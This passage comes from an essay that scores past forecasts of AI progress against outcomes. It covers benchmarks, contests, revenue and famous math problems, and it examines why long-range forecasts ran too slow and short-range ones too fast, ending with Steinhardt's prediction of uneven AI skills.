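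| Altman: best competitive programmer | Early 2025 | "Maybe" by end of 2025 | Mid-2026 | Too fast, about half a year |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | By September 2025 | Mid-2026, at Anthropic only | Too fast, 9 months or more |
| AI 2027: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast, about 10 points |
| Epoch AI writer: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | May 2025 | Above 50% | 40.7% | Too fast, at least 9 points |
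| Metaculus: Riemann hypothesis | July 2026 | 2040s | November 2026 | Too slow, 13 years or more |
| Lifland and colleagues: AI speeds up AI progress 1.7 times by November | August 2026 | Below 4% | About 1.7 times | Too slow, over 4.6 bits |

### Patterns in the errors

Every forecast in the table for three or more years ahead was too slow. Most forecasts for a year ahead or less missed by about ten points or by less than a year, and most were too fast.

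The short time span may not be the only reason the short-range forecasts were close. Six of them date from within about six months of OpenAI's announcement of o3, when reasoning models had just produced several large jumps and it was natural to expect more. Short-range forecasts from other periods did worse. Hypermind's one-year forecast for MATH is among the largest misses in the table, and Lifland and colleagues were badly surprised within three months. Ajeya Cotra did very well in the AI Digest survey, but her 2026 forecasts at Planned Obsolescence soon proved too cautious about software tasks.

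Hypermind's forecasters expected MATH scores to climb steadily, reaching 21% in 2023 and 31% in 2024. Nearly all their error came from a single jump in the first year, when Google's Minerva raised the top score. A longer forecast leaves more time for such a jump, but one can also come in the first few months.

Forecasts of benchmark scores were generally closer than forecasts of contests or famous problems. The AI Digest survey covered three more benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports the results. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks where 1 is the level of a human expert, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, which uses problems from professional hacking contests, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Of the five benchmark forecasts, including those for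 SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, one was clearly too fast, two were clearly too slow and two were nearly exact.

Forecasts about working practice depend on what people do as well as on what models can do. Amodei was much closer about his own company, where staff had strong reasons to use the models, than about the rest of the industry. By contrast, the survey's respondents underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the result, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

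Specialists in AI did better than generalists on AI questions. Across MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad, the XPT's domain experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Generalists still disagreed with one another about later questions, even though they knew they had been too slow. In the institute's newer panel of experts and superforecasters, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, the contest-programming benchmark, while the median forecast was low (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). By 2026 an open model had solved 83.8% of the problems in NVIDIA's test on that benchmark, though that figure isn't broken down by difficulty.

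Altman and Amodei both named dates that were too early. They had seen models that outsiders had not, which should have helped their forecasts, but they also sell those models. Access alone did not make people optimistic. When Alexander Wei joined OpenAI, he thought an olympiad gold in 2025 was very unlikely.

### Intuition and trends

Steinhardt blamed intuition for forecasts that are too slow, and the reasons some AI Digest respondents wrote offer a small test of this. On RE-Bench, people who forecast a score below 0.9 mostly gave weak reasons, such as that the number was a naive guess. People who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, which included the actual result, relied somewhat more on past rates of improvement. On Cybench, respondents who forecast too low often cited the difficulty of the problems instead of extending the trend. Some people also forecast more than 1.82 on RE-Bench, about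 the highest average the tasks allow, so guessing could produce errors in either direction.

Surveys show how unstable such intuitions are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) examines the same large survey of AI researchers that put a Millennium-type problem more than twenty years away. The survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey held a year before. Rewording a question could shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The forecast of "after 2043" was therefore imprecise, but it would have been too slow even if moved fifteen years earlier.

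Extending a trend is not reliable either. A straight-line forecast on MATH would have predicted much faster progress in 2023 than occurred, while extending the revenue trend gave forecasts that were too low. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two to three times a year, and it grew about 4.8 times. They had also started from a figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times from the older figure. Applying the same multiple to the newer figure would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall and faster growth than expected accounts for the rest.

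In the XPT, individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. This is weaker evidence for relying on trends than it first seems, because the 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, and many concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such algorithms.

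Forecasts of carbon capture are an example of the kind of mistake the algorithms avoided. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount. People expected too much change here but too little on the AI benchmarks, so the result over all 38 questions can't show that forecasters were too slow about AI because they ignored trends. That result is also about individuals' forecasts. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, but none that it beat the trend.

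### Sources of improvement that forecasters missed

Forecasters can reach the right number for the wrong reasons, and publishing their reasoning lets others check. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt listed ways a model might improve on Minerva's MATH score and how much each could add. A year later, he used the list to estimate where the gain had come from. He put the total at 18 points, although the actual gain was 19.3.

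| Source of improvement | Points he expected in 2022 | His estimate of what it added |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among many attempts | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
| More mathematical training data | About 5 | −1 |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 4, but it might not happen | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, but it might not happen | 5 |
| More training data in general | Not on the list | 2 |
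| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |

The biggest item on his list added nothing to the official score, because the rules excluded the better method of choosing that the researchers had found. Step-by-step reasoning contributed the most, though not in the way he had in mind, which was probably better prompts. The researchers had GPT-4 write solutions to training problems, then trained the model on those that reached the right answer. They did this only to get solutions in a tidy format, but a similar technique had earlier raised another model's score on school arithmetic problems from 74% to 82%.

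The last column is guesswork, because nobody outside OpenAI could retrain the model with one ingredient left out, but it is still more informative than the final score. Steinhardt's median was only three points off, partly because one source of improvement contributed nothing, several contributed more than he expected, and these errors cancelled out. Someone who compared only the 73% and the 69.6% would have found almost nothing to correct. Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data too, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respect. This one had seen far less specialised mathematical text than Minerva.

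The XPT's participants seem to have underestimated growth in both spending and algorithmic progress. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the growth rates implied by their forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI estimated that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' forecasts implied 6% to 11% and the experts' 6% to 20%. Over three years, spending grows by a factor of 1.4 at 11% a year, 2.4 at 34% and 7 at 91%. The superforecasters also expected algorithms to improve by a factor of only about 1.2 to 1.6 a year, against Epoch AI's 1.6 to 4.5. If the two effects multiply, the superforecasters' highest rates give a five- to sixfold improvement in three years, and Epoch AI's lowest rates give about tenfold. Epoch AI's figures are estimates too, but forecasters who expected so little growth in these inputs had little reason to expect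 an olympiad gold by 2025.

Reasoning models are the clearest example of a source of progress that hardly anyone included in their forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, many people thought in 2024 that progress from training larger language models was slowing, but by early 2025 reinforcement learning had produced systems that could win coding competitions.

This explanation fits the pattern of errors better than the first. A forecaster looking one year ahead can list most of the methods that will matter, because researchers are already working on them. Over three or four years, some of the gain will come from methods nobody has tried yet, which the forecaster can't list. Trend lines work better over these longer periods because past scores already reflect methods that nobody had listed. But they fail when new methods arrive faster than before, as seems to have happened in 2026.

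### Laboratories aiming at the target

A benchmark score can also rise because companies target that benchmark. Sarma and colleagues list this targeting, along with contamination, among the reasons benchmarks lose their value so quickly. If forecasters overlooked it, their forecasts should have been too slow mainly on the benchmarks that companies targeted most.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, companies did compete for the score, as some respondents expected, but the best score was lower than those respondents forecast. On Cybench, many expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but the best score was 20 points above the median forecast. Steinhardt's forecasts for two benchmarks in 2023 also count against the explanation. He slightly overestimated progress on MATH, even though researchers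 trained a model specifically for it, and slightly underestimated progress on MMLU, where GPT-4 set the record without any special training.

Deliberate effort probably mattered more for the olympiad and the famous problems. Christiano's 8% would have been reasonable if theorem proving had stayed as small a field as it was in 2022. Both companies that reached gold in 2025 prepared for it, and Anthropic later had Claude work directly on the Riemann hypothesis. Few people in 2022 or 2023 could have known that companies would treat such problems as tests of their models. But effort only helps if the methods are good enough, and OpenAI won contest medals in 2025 with general models that it had not trained for the contest. Deliberate effort is therefore a more convincing explanation of why AI reached some goals before others than of why forecasts were years too slow.

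### Which forecasts get counted

The selection of forecasts in the table makes long-range forecasters look slower than they were. Three rows give median dates that have not yet arrived: the survey of researchers and the Metaculus forecasts on the olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis. These rows could be in the table by December 2026 only because AI got there early. If a 2023 forecast gave a median of 2028 for a feat that AI will first manage in 2035, it was seven years too fast, but it can't be scored yet. Forecasts with fixed deadlines, such as gold by 2025 or a score in mid-2025, avoid this bias, and they were all too slow as well. The pattern is therefore real, but it rests on fewer cases than the table suggests, and most of these concern either MATH or the olympiad.

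The stalled APPS question illustrates the opposite bias, which hides fast progress. Most XPT questions are also still open, and the next large group will resolve in 2030.

Benchmark makers also choose problems that current models fail, so scores start low and have little room to fall. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. A forecaster therefore gets about a year of data, followed by about a year in which the result is still uncertain. Benchmark forecasts may look good partly because most of them cover short periods, which are the easiest to forecast. The rapid rise in scores also makes "no change" a much worse guess for a new benchmark than for the price of hydrogen.

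Some forecasts can't be scored, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were, and the median forecast was 40%. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its list of risks, so the question was never resolved.

Hypermind's miss on MATH became a warning against underestimating AI. Few people mention a forecast from the same contest that was too high. *AI forecasting one year in* records that forecasters expected 70.4% on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate interference, and progress was somewhat slower than that.

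The choice of forecasters matters too. In 2022 Steinhardt had the impression, mostly from informal conversations, that researchers in the field were even further off than the crowd. But a year later, the XPT's experts had done better than its superforecasters. He thought that people willing to register a forecast may be better at forecasting, and that writing down a number with a little money at stake makes people think harder than casual conversation does.

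### An uneven set of skills

Besides dates and scores, Steinhardt predicted the order in which abilities would arrive. He thought models would likely be superhuman at mathematics, programming and hacking by the time they matched people at tasks such as video recognition. He also warned against thinking of GPT2030 as a sped-up human, because it would fail at some things people find easy.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. The questions came in families of four closely related ones. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a model got credit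 for a family only if it was consistently right on all four questions across repeated tries.

Part of that drop occurs because even a small error rate compounds over repeated attempts. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The kind of error is more relevant to Steinhardt's prediction. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual errors than with questions about text or symbols.

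Kelly and colleagues' choice of questions favours this result. They kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and only if such a failure would look absurd, so the test doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The share of visual errors also depends on how many visual questions the test contains.

The gap was far bigger on a harder visual test. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested people and models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine puzzles (10.6%) and none from 11 of the 17 puzzle types. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. The results date from July 2026, the same month Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Stronger models have appeared since, and three people are a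 small comparison group, but neither fact could plausibly explain an 85-point gap.

Steinhardt's prediction has therefore held up well. Models were proving famous conjectures and beating the best contest programmers while they still miscounted objects in pictures. Hacking fits too. According to 80,000 Hours, AI has found software flaws that human experts had missed for decades. Strictly, his claim is about when models match people at tasks like video recognition, and neither exam establishes when that will be. But if models already surpass most professionals at several of the skills he listed, they will still surpass them when they match people at visual tasks. If "likely" meant 70% to 80%, the prediction gets a Brier score between 0.04 and 0.09 and at most about half a bit of surprise.

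The prediction was also easier than one with a date, because Steinhardt only needed to get the order right. AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players years before, so the idea that AI would surpass people at some skills before others was already familiar in 2023. He expected physical skills to come later still, partly because data from the physical world is expensive to collect. He gave a 40% chance that by 2030 a general-purpose model would be able to assemble a scale-model Ferrari without help.
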